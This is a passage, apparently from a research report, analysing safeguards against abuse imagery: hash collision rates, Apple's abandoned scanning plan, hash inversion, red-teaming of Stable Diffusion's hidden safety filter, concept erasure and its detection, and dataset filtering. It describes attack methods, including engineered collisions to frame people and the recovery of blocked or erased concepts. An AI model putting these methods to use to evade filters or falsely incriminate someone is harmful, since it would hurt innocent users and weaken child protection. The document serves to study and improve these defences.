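PhotoDNA's closest false match was at a distance of 144. In a more varied set of 160,000 photographs, Steinebach had found nothing closer than 221 except a correct match. Subject matter seems to explain much of the difference, since neither function produced any false matches on a separate collection of pictures without people.

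Faces are harder to tell apart partly because their hash bits are less balanced. In pictures without people, each of NeuralHash's 96 bits was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. In pictures of faces, 30 bits fell outside that range. If a bit is 1 in 80% of pictures, two random pictures agree on it 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with 50% for a balanced bit. But these biases alone would only lower the expected number of pictures before the first collision from 2⁴⁸ to 2⁴³·⁵. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because two faces that agree on some bits tend to agree on others.

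Heavily blurring the faces increased the number of photographs that shared a NeuralHash with a different picture, from 24 to 588. The researchers tested blurring because abusers may blur pictures to hide their own identity.

PhotoDNA missed 24.1% and 17.8% of similar pictures in Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's tests, but these figures may overstate the share of true copies it missed. Their set of similar pictures includes separate photographs of a person in nearly the same pose, which a hash function meant to recognise copies could reasonably treat as different. In Steinebach's tests, PhotoDNA missed less than 2% of heavily compressed copies at either threshold.

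Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their NeuralHash results and was looking for solutions. The researchers also state that their PhotoDNA results are accurate for the version now in use. Apple replaced NeuralHash on its computers around the end of 2023 without explanation. The new version again produced 12 false matches among unblurred faces, but more than 1,000 among heavily blurred ones.

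Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge several limits to their evidence. The celebrities in their collection mostly face the camera, and more than 70% of the pictures show white people. They counted only identical NeuralHashes, although they understand from Apple's documents that the planned system would also have accepted close ones, which would mean fewer misses and more false matches. They took their PhotoDNA thresholds from earlier studies. They also asked organisations with lawful access to abuse material to help with a test, but none had agreed by the time they submitted the paper.

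They describe their NeuralHash collisions as the first exact natural ones, but the software company Roboflow had already found two. Its *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reports a search through 1.43 million pictures of all kinds, in which a nail matched a ski and a hatchet matched a worm, all on plain backgrounds. The search produced two false matches in about a trillion pairs of pictures, while the faces produced 12 in about 20 billion, a rate roughly 300 times as high.

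### Effective hash length

A 96-bit hash with this many collisions separates faces no better than a much shorter hash whose bits are perfectly random. The length of that shorter hash is called the effective hash length. For NeuralHash and unblurred faces, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. Of the 202,599 photographs, 24 shared a hash with a different picture, which is about 1 in 8,400.
2. The researchers compared each photograph with about 202,600 others, so the chance of a false match per comparison was about 1 in 8,400 × 202,600, or 1 in 1.7 billion.
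3. Two random hashes of n bits match with a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ, and 2³⁰·⁷ is about 1.7 billion.

The effective length is therefore 30.7 bits. It gives a quick estimate of how often an innocent upload would match something on a list:

chance of a false match ≈ L / 2ⁿ′

where L is the number of hashes on the list and n′ is the effective length. The estimate works as long as the result is small. For a hypothetical list of one million face images, it gives 1,000,000 / 1.7 billion, so about one innocent face photograph in 1,700 would match.

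PhotoDNA's hash is twelve times as long as NeuralHash's, but its effective length for faces is only 34.2 bits at a threshold of 150 and 29.2 bits at 175. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that both functions miss the 2008 target of no more than one wrong flag in 50 billion by many orders of magnitude. This is right if the target is a rate per image, but PhotoDNA comes much closer if it is a rate per comparison. At a threshold of 150, 34.2 bits means one false match in about 20 billion comparisons, or 2.5 times the permitted rate. That estimate rests on a single pair of photographs, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. At 175, where the researchers found 32 false matches, the rate per comparison is still about 80 times the target.

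### A threshold of thirty matches

Under Apple's 2021 plan, a user's device would have attached an encrypted record to each photograph uploaded to iCloud. Apple's servers could have read the records of matching photographs only after the account passed a threshold, which the company expected to set at 30 matches (Apple, 2021).

Apple chose this number after comparing 100 million ordinary photographs with hashes of NCMEC's collection and finding three false matches. A separate test on about 500,000 pictures of adult pornography found none. To be cautious, Apple assumed a rate of one false match per million photographs, about 33 times the measured rate. At the assumed rate, an account would need nearly six million photographs before its chance of 30 false matches reached Apple's limit of one in a trillion.

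The estimate for faces is less reassuring. The table assumes a list of one million face images, an effective length of 30.7 bits and an account that contains only innocent photographs of faces.

| Photographs in the account | Expected false matches | Chance of at least 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.7 | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| 25,000 | 14.3 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 50,000 | 28.7 | About 43% |

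An account with 10,000 face photographs would have several false matches but almost never reach the threshold. An account with 50,000 would often reach it. The threshold protects users very well when the expected number of false matches is far below 30, but this protection disappears quickly as that number approaches 30.

These chances, and so the promised error rate, depend heavily on the assumption that each photograph matches or fails to match independently of the others. But people take several shots of the same scene and many pictures of the same few faces, so if one shot falsely matches a listed hash, the next may match it too. As an extreme case, suppose the 10,000 photographs consist of 1,000 bursts of ten, and all ten pictures in a burst share a hash. The expected number of false matches is still 5.7, but if the system counts every picture separately, three matching bursts are enough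 to reach 30. The chance of reaching 30 then rises from less than one in a trillion to about 2%.

The face estimate also has an important weakness as a forecast for Apple's system, because nobody outside the project knows how long the hash list would have been or what share of its images showed faces clearly. Apple planned to include only hashes that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had submitted independently, which would have shortened the list. Apple's own test is better evidence in one respect, because it used hashes of real abuse images, but the company did not describe the 100 million photographs, and outsiders cannot repeat the test. Apple's figure may be nearer the truth for an ordinary mixed library, but it is less reassuring for someone with tens of thousands of portraits.

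### Apple's plan and its withdrawal

Apple's plan drew immediate criticism when it was announced in early August 2021. Some security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, feared that governments would use the system for mass surveillance. Apple published its security review on 13 August to answer such concerns, as MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported.

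Engineered collisions followed within days. On 18 August, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021) that someone had found NeuralHash in an existing version of Apple's phone software and worked out how it operated. He added that the first pair of different pictures with the same hash had already appeared. He called the plan "a bad idea from the start" and thought Apple had not considered how adversaries would treat the system as a whole.

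Apple replied that people had analysed a generic version of NeuralHash, not the final one, according to Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions*. The cryptographer Matthew Green expected the final version to have collisions too. Apple's stronger defence was that the system did not depend on NeuralHash alone. After an account passed 30 matches, a second, secret hash function on Apple's servers would check the matching pictures, and then employees would look at low-resolution copies before reporting anyone. Apple had described these checks in its security review before anyone engineered a collision.

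The value of the second hash depends on how much it differs from the first. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a blog post written at the time, points out that the second check helps only if two pictures with the same NeuralHash are unlikely to match under the second function. Suppose each function falsely matches one face photograph in 1,700. If their errors are independent, both will falsely match the same photograph about once in three million. If both functions respond to similar features, their errors will coincide more often and the second check will add less. Apple did not publish figures on this overlap.

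Apple paused the plan on 3 September 2021, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023), and abandoned it on 7 December 2022. That day it also made end-to-end encryption available for iCloud photographs. Its statement, printed in full in MacRumors' *Apple Abandons Controversial Plans to Detect Known CSAM in iCloud Photos* (2022), said that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data".

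Collisions were not the only reason Apple abandoned its plan to detect CSAM. In 2023, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, warned that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new weaknesses to exploit and could lead to demands to search for other kinds of content. Both objections, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Provides Further Clarity on Why It Abandoned Plan to Detect CSAM* (2023), would apply even if the hash function never made a mistake.

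The withdrawal also harmed victims. Two women sued Apple, alleging that images of their childhood abuse had circulated on iCloud for years while the company chose not to use available detection tools, and they cited the abandoned NeuralHash plan. They wanted to represent about 2,680 victims and sought $32.8 billion, according to *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 and said that protecting children was up to lawmakers (BNN Bloomberg, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*, 2026).

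### Framing an innocent person

An attacker could use an engineered collision to frame someone. They would alter a harmless picture until its hash matched a listed one, then send the picture to the victim, hoping a scanning system would report that person.

Hintersdorf and colleagues tested how often such alteration works on NeuralHash. With white-box access, they tried to make each of 10,000 ordinary pictures match an entry on a stand-in list made from photographs of dogs, and succeeded with 90.8%. Most of the altered pictures had patches of odd colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice. Deryck and colleagues have constructed exact collisions for PhotoDNA too.

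Framing someone takes more than a picture with a matching hash. The attacker also has to know at least one hash on the list. Apple planned to encrypt the list on users' devices, but Educated Guesswork notes that anyone with a listed picture and the hash function can calculate that picture's hash, so some hashes would probably leak. Under Apple's plan, the victim would then have had to keep about 30 of the attacker's matching pictures and upload them to iCloud. The pictures would also have had to match under the secret second hash. Finally, an employee would have looked at them and seen that they were harmless.

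Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, told Vice that the most an attacker could do was annoy Apple's reviewers with useless pictures. That seems fair for a single attack on a system with every layer in place. Even then, strangers might look at a person's private photographs by mistake, and a large number of engineered matches could overwhelm the reviewers. The risk is greater on a service that suspends or reports an account after one match, before anyone looks at the picture.

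Hintersdorf and colleagues also describe how a government could use false matches to identify supporters of an opposition movement. It could alter pictures that support the movement so that they match the list, then let them spread on social media. It could also try to add political pictures to the list directly. To guard against such additions, Apple's design required agreement between organisations under different governments and let outside auditors check the list. Apple's reviewers would also have reported only pictures that visibly showed abuse. These protections would do little if the same government controlled both the list and the reviewers.

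### Damage to neighbouring concepts

Concept erasure also makes errors near the boundary of what it prohibits. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion with 79 everyday objects. For each object, they wrote 64 prompts that varied its size, colour and material, such as "small red wooden car", and generated four pictures per prompt. A classifier checked whether each picture contained the requested object.

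In the table, lower figures are better in the columns about erased concepts, and higher figures in the column about other concepts. MACE and SPM are two more erasure methods.

| Model | Erased concept and its variants still drawn | Other concepts still drawn | Kinds of vehicle still drawn after erasing "vehicle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7% | 92.2% | 95.7% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 94.2% |
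| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 95.4% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 91.6% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 94.8% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 94.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 93.2% |

Every method damaged the model's ability to draw things it was supposed to preserve, and the damage was greatest for concepts close to the erased one. In one example, erasing "blue couch" left every model unable to draw a blue chair, which should have been preserved. Yet after "bird" was erased, all the models could still draw a red bird, a variant of the concept they were meant to lose.

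PhotoDNA also made both kinds of error on faces, but a platform can trade one for the other by moving the match threshold. As in the recovery tests, erasure methods with greater resistance often have lower quality, but some methods are worse than others on both. SPM did worst in both of the first two columns, so its poor preservation did not bring stronger erasure. UCE preserved the most but let more variants through than RECE, MACE or AdvUnlearn.

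Erasing a broad category did little to stop models from generating examples of it. With "vehicle" erased, prompts for cars, buses and bicycles still produced a vehicle more than 91% of the time with every method. In seven of the eleven categories tested, including animals, food and furniture, the figure stayed above 80% for all six methods. The rate for kitchen items fell further, from 94.5% to between 59% and 66%. The failure is less surprising for methods such as ESD, because training against a name doesn't require the model to treat "bicycle" as an example of "vehicle".

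A developer could try to erase each subtype separately. For objects such as couches and teddy bears, Saha and colleagues found that erasing variants one after another worked much better than erasing them all at once. When they tried to erase all 63 variants of "couch" together, the models still generated couches. But even erasing variants one at a time requires the developer to think of every variant in advance, and each additional edit risks damaging related concepts.

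The researchers also found a subtler side effect, in which an attribute of the erased object moves to another object. After they erased "bench", a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. The unedited model already gave the second object the wrong attribute in about 35% of pictures, and erasure raised this to between 52% and 61%. A test that only checks whether the bench is gone would count the wooden bird as a success.

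These results come from household objects and were scored by automatic classifiers, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other concepts. *Erasing More Than Intended* (2025), which covers more than 100 concepts, also found that erasure distorted pictures of things nobody had asked to remove. If the same happens when erasure is used for child protection, the ability to generate ordinary pictures of children would be among those most at risk, because such pictures are close to the prohibited concept.

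Newer methods try to confine the damage. *GRACE* (Gong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) first identifies the directions in the network's internal activity most associated with the unwanted concept. It then trains small add-on layers, penalises them for changing anything outside those directions, and activates them mainly when a partly generated picture shows signs of the concept. Compared with the average of five earlier methods, this lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance on content to be preserved by 52% and suppressed the unwanted concepts more strongly. But someone with the weights could presumably remove the added layers, so this method, like Safe Latent Diffusion, suits closed-weight models best.

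### Who bears the cost of an error

False matches and collateral damage are alike mostly in that both tend to affect faces or objects that resemble the target, but their consequences are very different. A false match can lead a company to suspect a particular person of a serious crime, and that person may not know that a hash caused the suspicion. A model that can no longer draw a blue chair is a worse tool, but its user can see the fault at once and may be able to switch to another model.

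This difference affects how many errors are tolerable and how they can be fixed. Losing a third of a model's other abilities would be a commercial problem for its developer, whereas wrongly reporting even a tiny fraction of a billion users would harm many people. A reviewer can catch a false match before anyone is accused, but a developer can restore a lost ability only by repairing the model. An attacker can also engineer a collision to incriminate a chosen victim, but cannot use collateral damage to do the same.

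## What a safeguard reveals about what it blocks

A hash list stores information about every picture on it, and erasing a concept changes a model's weights. Someone who obtains the list or the weights may therefore learn what the safeguard blocks. For hashes, researchers call this inversion, which means reconstructing some of an image's content from its hash alone.

The harm depends on how much of an image can be recovered from its hash. The least serious leak reveals only the kind of content, such as whether the image is a portrait or a landscape. A more serious leak gives a rough likeness, which shows a pose, the outline of a body or the shape of a face. The most serious leak reveals a person whom a friend or an employer could recognise. Researchers have recovered rough likenesses from the hashes that platforms use, but the evidence that recognisable images of people can be recovered is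 much weaker.

### Microsoft's claim about PhotoDNA

Microsoft tells organisations that a PhotoDNA hash "is not reversible, and therefore cannot be used to recreate an image". An early test seemed to support this. In *Privacy Verification of PhotoDNA Based on Machine Learning*, Nadeem, Franqueira and Zhai (2019) classified pictures from their hashes alone with 57.2% accuracy, and concluded that PhotoDNA resists such attacks.

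Other researchers interpret a similar figure the opposite way. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* reported correctly classifying up to 52% of NeuralHashes in some categories. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) list this as a successful attack in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*. Neither percentage means much without the number of categories, because guessing would be right 50% of the time with two equally common categories but 10% of the time with ten.

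*Inverting PhotoDNA* (Athalye, 2021) challenged Microsoft's claim more directly. Athalye trained a neural network on pairs of pictures and PhotoDNA hashes, then gave it the hashes of pictures outside its training data. The network produced what Athalye calls "thumbnail-quality" reproductions, with visible faces and rough body shapes.

Some details in these reproductions come from the training pictures instead of the hash. PhotoDNA discards colour, so the colours are guesses. A network trained only on celebrities' faces tended to turn other pictures into faces. Another, trained on pictures from Reddit, sometimes added traces of "image unavailable" notices, because its training set contained many of them. Athalye chose most of the published examples for their quality, although the post includes five random ones. Still, the reproductions follow the layout of the originals closely enough to show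 that Microsoft's claim is wrong for rough likenesses. Deryck and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their mathematical description of PhotoDNA.

### Hashes of people's own intimate pictures

Inversion matters most for services that ask victims to submit hashes of their own pictures. NCMEC runs one called Take It Down, for people who were under 18 when someone took a sexual picture of them. The user's device computes the hash, the picture stays on the device, and NCMEC makes the hash available to participating platforms. Hawkes and colleagues confirmed that the service used PDQ, and they say it received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes in 2023.

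They tested inversion on PDQ, PhotoDNA, NeuralHash and aHash, a simple function much like the sixteen-bit toy hash. For each, they trained a network on 1,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, which took about 86 hours on a graphics card released in 2015, so cost would deter few attackers. The reconstructed images showed hair length, face shape and some of the background. Judging by eye, the researchers thought the reconstructions from PhotoDNA were the best. Those from PDQ had smooth, realistic faces but tended to be less like the originals.

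The researchers also hashed each reconstruction and its original, then measured the share of bits that matched. Because the result depends on the hash function used for this check, they repeated it with three functions.

| Hash inverted | Average agreement, checked with aHash | Checked with PDQ | Checked with NeuralHash | Best single result, checked with PDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aHash | 96.4% | 57.7% | 68.1% | 71.9% |
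| PDQ | 65.6% | 54.8% | 59.9% | 69.5% |
| NeuralHash | 71.4% | 53.2% | 72.6% | 67.2% |
| PhotoDNA | 87.0% | 61.3% | 73.9% | 72.7% |

Two unrelated pictures agree on about half their hash bits by chance, and two portraits of different people probably agree on more. Hawkes and colleagues are therefore mistaken to argue that even a score of about 50% means half of the picture's features came back. Their study has no control that compares each face with a stranger's.

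The PDQ results look weak by this standard. At 54.8% agreement, the average reconstruction from a PDQ hash differed from its original in 116 of 256 bits, while unrelated pictures should differ in about 128. Even the best reconstruction from any of the four hashes differed by 70 bits, more than twice the suggested match threshold of 30.

A reconstructed face can look realistic and still be the wrong face, because a good generator fills gaps with plausible details. *Model Inversion Attack Against Deep Hashing* (2025) used a diffusion model to reconstruct high-resolution faces from other neural-network hashes, and such generators will probably make images reconstructed from PhotoDNA and PDQ hashes look sharper too. Hawkes and colleagues did not test whether anyone could pick the right person from a set of photographs, and Madden and colleagues could not match their reconstructions to the real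 faces.

None of this justifies promising that inversion is impossible. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023 and received no reply. In July 2026 NCMEC was still telling users that nobody could recreate their pictures from the hashes.

Adults can use a similar service, StopNCII.org, which relies on PDQ and PhotoDNA. According to its *FAQ*, it sends hashes to all its partner platforms and to new ones as they join. Users can withdraw a case, but platforms may continue to act on hashes they already have. A victim therefore can't count on withdrawing a hash once it has been shared, and attackers may have better reconstruction methods in a few years.

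An attacker would first have to obtain the hashes, by breaking into a platform or working at one. Neither service requires a name, so a stolen hash might yield only a rough picture of an unidentified person. That is still a serious intrusion if the picture is sexual. Hawkes and colleagues want services to protect hashes almost as carefully as the pictures.

They advise people to submit a picture only if it is already online or they have serious reason to expect that someone will upload it. This seems sensible for a person with no reason to worry, but it should not discourage someone facing blackmail, because the blackmailer already has the original and is threatening to publish it. For that person, the chance to block the upload is probably worth the smaller risk of a leaked hash.

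### Why a hash with fewer collisions leaks more

A hash function that rarely produces false matches has to keep a lot of information about each picture. Suppose that a fraction p of all pictures share a particular hash. An innocent picture then has a probability p of matching it, and someone who learns the hash can rule out every picture outside that fraction. Measured in bits, the information gained is

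log₂(1/p)

For NeuralHash and photographs of faces, p is about 1 in 1.7 billion, which gives the effective length of 30.7 bits. One more perfectly random bit would halve the rate of false matches, but it would necessarily also halve the number of pictures that could have produced the hash.

Cryptographic hashes distinguish pictures even better than perceptual hashes do, but a network cannot learn to invert them in this way because similar pictures have unrelated hashes. Networks that invert perceptual hashes rely on similar pictures having similar hashes, which is also what makes edited copies recognisable.

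Madden and colleagues found that longer hashes gave better reconstructions. On a similarity score where 1 means identical pictures, reconstructed faces scored 0.57 with PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits, 0.44 with PDQ's 256 and 0.29 with NeuralHash's 96. For more varied pictures, the scores fell to 0.41, 0.26 and 0.14, and the team considered the reconstruction a failure. They recommend shorter hashes for privacy, but those would produce more false matches.

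How well an image can be reconstructed from its hash depends on what the bits record as well as how many there are. aHash is far shorter than PhotoDNA, but Hawkes and colleagues got reconstructions of similar quality from both. Each aHash bit records whether one part of the picture is light or dark, which is easy to turn back into an image. NeuralHash's bits do not correspond to fixed positions in the picture, which may make reconstruction harder.

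### The hidden list in Stable Diffusion's filter

Image generators can also have lists to protect. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with a filter that checked each finished picture before the user saw it, but the model's developers did not document what it blocked. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) uses the public code to reconstruct how the filter worked.

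The filter used the CLIP model to turn the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. It then compared this embedding with 17 stored ones, using the cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a is the picture's embedding and b is a stored one. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction, and it falls as their directions diverge. The filter blacked out the picture if its similarity to any stored embedding exceeded that embedding's threshold. Three further embeddings, for "special care" concepts, made the filter stricter when a picture resembled them.

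The filter was a matching system with a stored list, a measure of closeness and a threshold. It differed from a hash list mainly in that its entries represented words instead of known pictures, so it could block a picture nobody had seen before.

The developers published the embeddings but not the words they were computed from. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by computing embeddings for many candidates and checking which ones matched the stored values, much as someone might recover a weak password from its hash. They point out that this would have worked even if CLIP were a cryptographic hash function, because the number of plausible words is small. Nobody could guess a secret picture this way, because it has far too many possible versions.

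The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 main concepts exactly and found very close matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sexual content or nudity, and none concerned violence. The three special-care concepts all referred to children. After publishing, they learned that another project's public files already contained a plain list of the concepts, which confirmed their result.

The developers said they hid the words to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues accept this as a valid reason but think the secrecy did more harm than good. Companies that built products on Stable Diffusion could not tell that the filter ignored violence, so they did not know they needed another safeguard for it. The secrecy also made errors harder to find. In a small test, the filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of one well-known politician but none when the researchers substituted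 other people.

### Identifying an erased concept from the weights

Concept erasure needs no stored list, but the altered weights can reveal what a developer erased. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduced TRACER, a method that identifies erased concepts by comparing a model's weights before and after erasure.

Comparing a model's weights before and after UCE can reveal which concepts the developer erased, because the change in weights affects the erased words most. TRACER searches a vocabulary for the words that best account for this change, and estimates the number of erased concepts by finding the point where the remaining candidates stop standing out. It takes seconds and does not generate any images.

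Deng and colleagues assumed an adversary who has the original weights, the edited weights and a vocabulary that includes the erased concepts. The adversary did not need to know which erasure method the developer had used or how many concepts had been erased. These conditions are realistic for an edited version of a public open-weight model, but not for a closed-weight service.

TRACER succeeded only if it named every erased concept and no others. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it identified single erased objects every time for all twelve erasure methods. When UCE had erased 20 objects together, it found the exact set every time. Its lowest score for objects in any image generator was 94%, for example when ESD had erased five. Its lowest score was 92% for artists' styles and 90% across two video generators.

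A more obvious approach is to generate pictures with both models and look for what has disappeared. Deng and colleagues tried this on models from which ESD had erased five objects. It found only 16.2% of the targets, even when given the correct number of targets, while TRACER found all of them. Part of the difference is probably due to collateral damage, since concepts near the target may also disappear from the pictures.

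TRACER also identified the concepts that STEREO and AdvUnlearn had erased, so making a concept harder to bring back evidently does not hide its removal.

TRACER has identified erased objects and painters, but it has not been tested on the most worrying use, exposing people whose likenesses a developer erased to protect their privacy. Deng and colleagues give this example but left faces out of their evaluation because the erasure methods also damaged unrelated content, which made the models a poor test of selective erasure. To find a private individual, an adversary would also need that person's name in the vocabulary.

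### Exposing a person or exposing a policy

Inverting a hash exposes a person's picture, but identifying an erased concept reveals only what the developer decided the model should not depict. It also gives the adversary no new ability, because they already have the original model, which can still depict the concept.

Exposing the decision usually does little harm. Nobody learns much from discovering that a developer tried to erase nudity, and the public may benefit from knowing that a filter ignores violence. Exposing the erasure of a person's name can do more harm, because that person may have requested it after being harassed, and revealing the request could attract more harassment. Deng and colleagues also warn that an adversary who knows which concept was erased can concentrate on recovering it.

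### Private lists, public policies

The simplest protection for a hash list is to keep it on servers and limit who has access. But many organisations hold copies, and any one of them could leak the list. Keeping a model's weights on a server likewise prevents the comparison that TRACER needs. The drawback is that outsiders can't check what the safeguard blocks. Rando and colleagues note that OpenAI described the filter for its DALL·E generator only in general terms, which raised concerns about hidden censorship.

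Hawkes and colleagues favour a cryptographic method called private set intersection. Two parties each hold a set and learn only which items the sets have in common, or only one of them learns this. For a service such as Take It Down, let X be the hashes that a victim submits and Y the hashes of all the pictures on a platform. The platform would learn only

X ∩ Y

which are the hashes found in both sets. If nobody ever uploads the victim's picture, its hash stays confidential. If somebody does, the platform already has the picture, so learning the hash reveals little more.

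One obstacle is that a victim submits a few hashes while a large platform stores billions of pictures, and ordinary two-party protocols are slow with sets that large. NCMEC could help by acting as a third party, but in 2024 Hawkes and colleagues knew of no protocol that used a third party and also handled such unequal sets efficiently. Hawkes and Weinert have since compared 20 protocols that outsource the work to a server (*SoK*, 2026).

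Edited copies are another obstacle, because basic set intersection finds identical items and an edited picture usually has a slightly different hash. Kulshrestha and Mayer, in *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* (2021), designed protocols for private hash matching in encrypted services. According to a presentation to the IETF, which develops internet standards, the server learns whether the user's hash is on the list in the exact version, or whether the hash is within a set distance of an entry in the approximate version. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) also combines threshold matching with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data.

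Private matching does not make the list trustworthy. If nobody can read the entries, users can't tell whether a government has added political pictures. Hawkes and colleagues point to work by Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) on letting the public verify private matching systems.

Cryptography of this kind does not help a developer who releases an edited open-weight model, because TRACER works from the published weights. The developer should assume that others can identify the erased concepts, and should warn anyone who asks to have their likeness erased. For broad categories, publishing the policy has little downside and helps companies see which further safeguards they need. Rando and colleagues recommend that developers also publish known failures and provide a contact for reporting new ones. To follow this advice, a developer can document that a model blocks sexual content or the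 likenesses of private individuals without naming those individuals.

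## Leaving the concept out of the training data

Concept erasure starts with a model that can already depict the unwanted concept, and if the developer has published that model, people can keep using it. Filtering the concept out of the training data avoids this problem. In theory, a model trained without examples of a concept should be unable to depict it, and there is no earlier version to go back to. Creţu and colleagues, who ran the first test of this idea for child protection, note that other researchers have called filtering the "gold standard" for disabling unwanted abilities.

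### Cleaning a dataset with hashes

Developers usually collect training images from the web with little cleaning. They trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned web images. In 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford University, reported that LAION-5B contained known CSAM. LAION, which compiled the collection, later released a cleaned version. According to Creţu and colleagues, the removal relied on keywords and hashes of known material.

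Hash matching is better suited to filtering training data than to checking uploads. Web crawlers gathered most of the training images, so few are likely to come from someone trying to evade the check. A false match also only removes an image from the training set and doesn't lead to an accusation, so a developer can use a looser match threshold. Wrongly discarding one image in 1,000 from a collection of a billion would remove a million images, but that would hardly affect the model.

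But hashes find only known material, and a cleaned release of a dataset doesn't change models already trained on the old one. Kale and colleagues point out that retraining such a model from scratch can be prohibitively expensive, and that the person who discovers the problem may not be the model's developer. They argue that CSAM calls for a strict guarantee that the illegal images have no effect on what the model produces. A model trained without those images would meet that standard but could still combine what it learned about children with what it learned from adult pornography. To prevent this, a developer has to remove images of children, adult pornography, or both from the training data.

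### Choosing what to remove

The most drastic option is to remove all pictures of people. Nichol and colleagues did this in 2022 for the GLIDE model and could not get it to draw any people, but few customers would want such a generator. Another option is to remove only sexual content. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out images with a high automatic score for explicitness, but others later showed that the model could still produce explicit pictures.

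Creţu and colleagues chose to remove images of children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Child-safety organisations also recommend keeping children out of any training set that includes adult sexual content. The team counted any depiction of a person under 18 as an image of a child, including drawings, sculptures and pictures that show only part of the body, since a model can learn from those too.

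### Finding the images of children

The team tested more than 20 automatic detectors on two hand-labelled samples. One held 10,000 images from CC3M, a collection with carefully edited captions, and the other held 2,000 from LAION-Face, a subset of LAION in which every image contains a face. Some detectors used the image, some the caption, and some both. For each kind, the table gives the detector that found the most children.

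| Sample | Information used | Images of children found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| CC3M | Image | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| LAION-Face | Image | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The combined detectors flag an image if either part flags it, so they catch more images of children but also produce both parts' false positives. Some of these are crude, as when a program that searches captions for the letters "brat" flags every caption containing "celebration".

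Children appear in about 7% of CC3M's images. In a collection of a billion images with the same share, a detector that finds 93.9% of the images with children would miss more than four million. It would also discard many harmless images. When the team ran this detector on all of CC3M, it removed 27.2% of the images, and roughly three-quarters of those probably showed no child.

Time and money also limit the choice of detector. The most effective one for LAION-Face would have needed an estimated 11,920 days and $23,400 to label the whole collection, so the team used the CC3M detector there too, although it found only 87.3% of the children. After filtering, about 9,800 images of children remained in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face.

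### Counting attempts

To judge whether filtering made a difference, Creţu and colleagues needed a measure of how hard it is to get an unwanted picture. They describe misuse as a game. The adversary may first adapt the model, then submits a prompt, and wins if the resulting picture shows what they wanted. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

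1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The difficulty is the smallest number of attempts, n, for which the chance of at least one success reaches a chosen level, which the team set at 95%. Suppose a quarter of attempts to generate a picture of a red bicycle succeed, so r = 0.25. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.75ⁿ, which is 5.6% after ten attempts and falls below 5%, to 4.2%, after eleven, so the difficulty is 11.

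A developer can turn this into a safety requirement by counting time:

t₁ + t₂ · n ≥ t_max

- t₁ is the time needed to adapt the model, or zero if the adversary uses it as it is.
- t₂ is the time needed to make and check one picture.
- t_max is the time for which the developer wants the safeguard to hold.

The team suggests 20 years as an example of t_max. If each picture takes ten seconds, 20 years allows about 63 million attempts, so the success rate would have to be below about one in 21 million. For an open-weight model, t₁ matters most, and the team thinks adapting the model should take about as much effort as training a new one. The adaptations they tested took less than an hour.

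### What filtering changed

The team trained image generators from scratch on both collections, with and without filtering, and kept everything else the same, including the order of the data and the random starting values. The models had the same design as Stable Diffusion 1 but were trained on far less data. The target was their lawful stand-in for CSAM, a child wearing glasses. Paid raters looked at the generated pictures, and an attempt counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses.

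| How the team used the filtered model | Attempts needed, CC3M | Attempts needed, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| With prompts they wrote themselves | 12 | 9 |
| With prompts from an automated search | 9 | 7 |
| After further training on pictures of children | One more than the unfiltered model | Same as the unfiltered model |

Koltermann (2026) puts the extra effort at up to ten attempts in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a press release from the German research centre CISPA. That figure implies the unfiltered CC3M model needed about two attempts.

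The increase from two attempts to twelve means that the success rate per attempt fell from at least 78% to less than 24%. Filtering therefore made the model much worse at the task, but someone who can try again every few seconds would barely notice.

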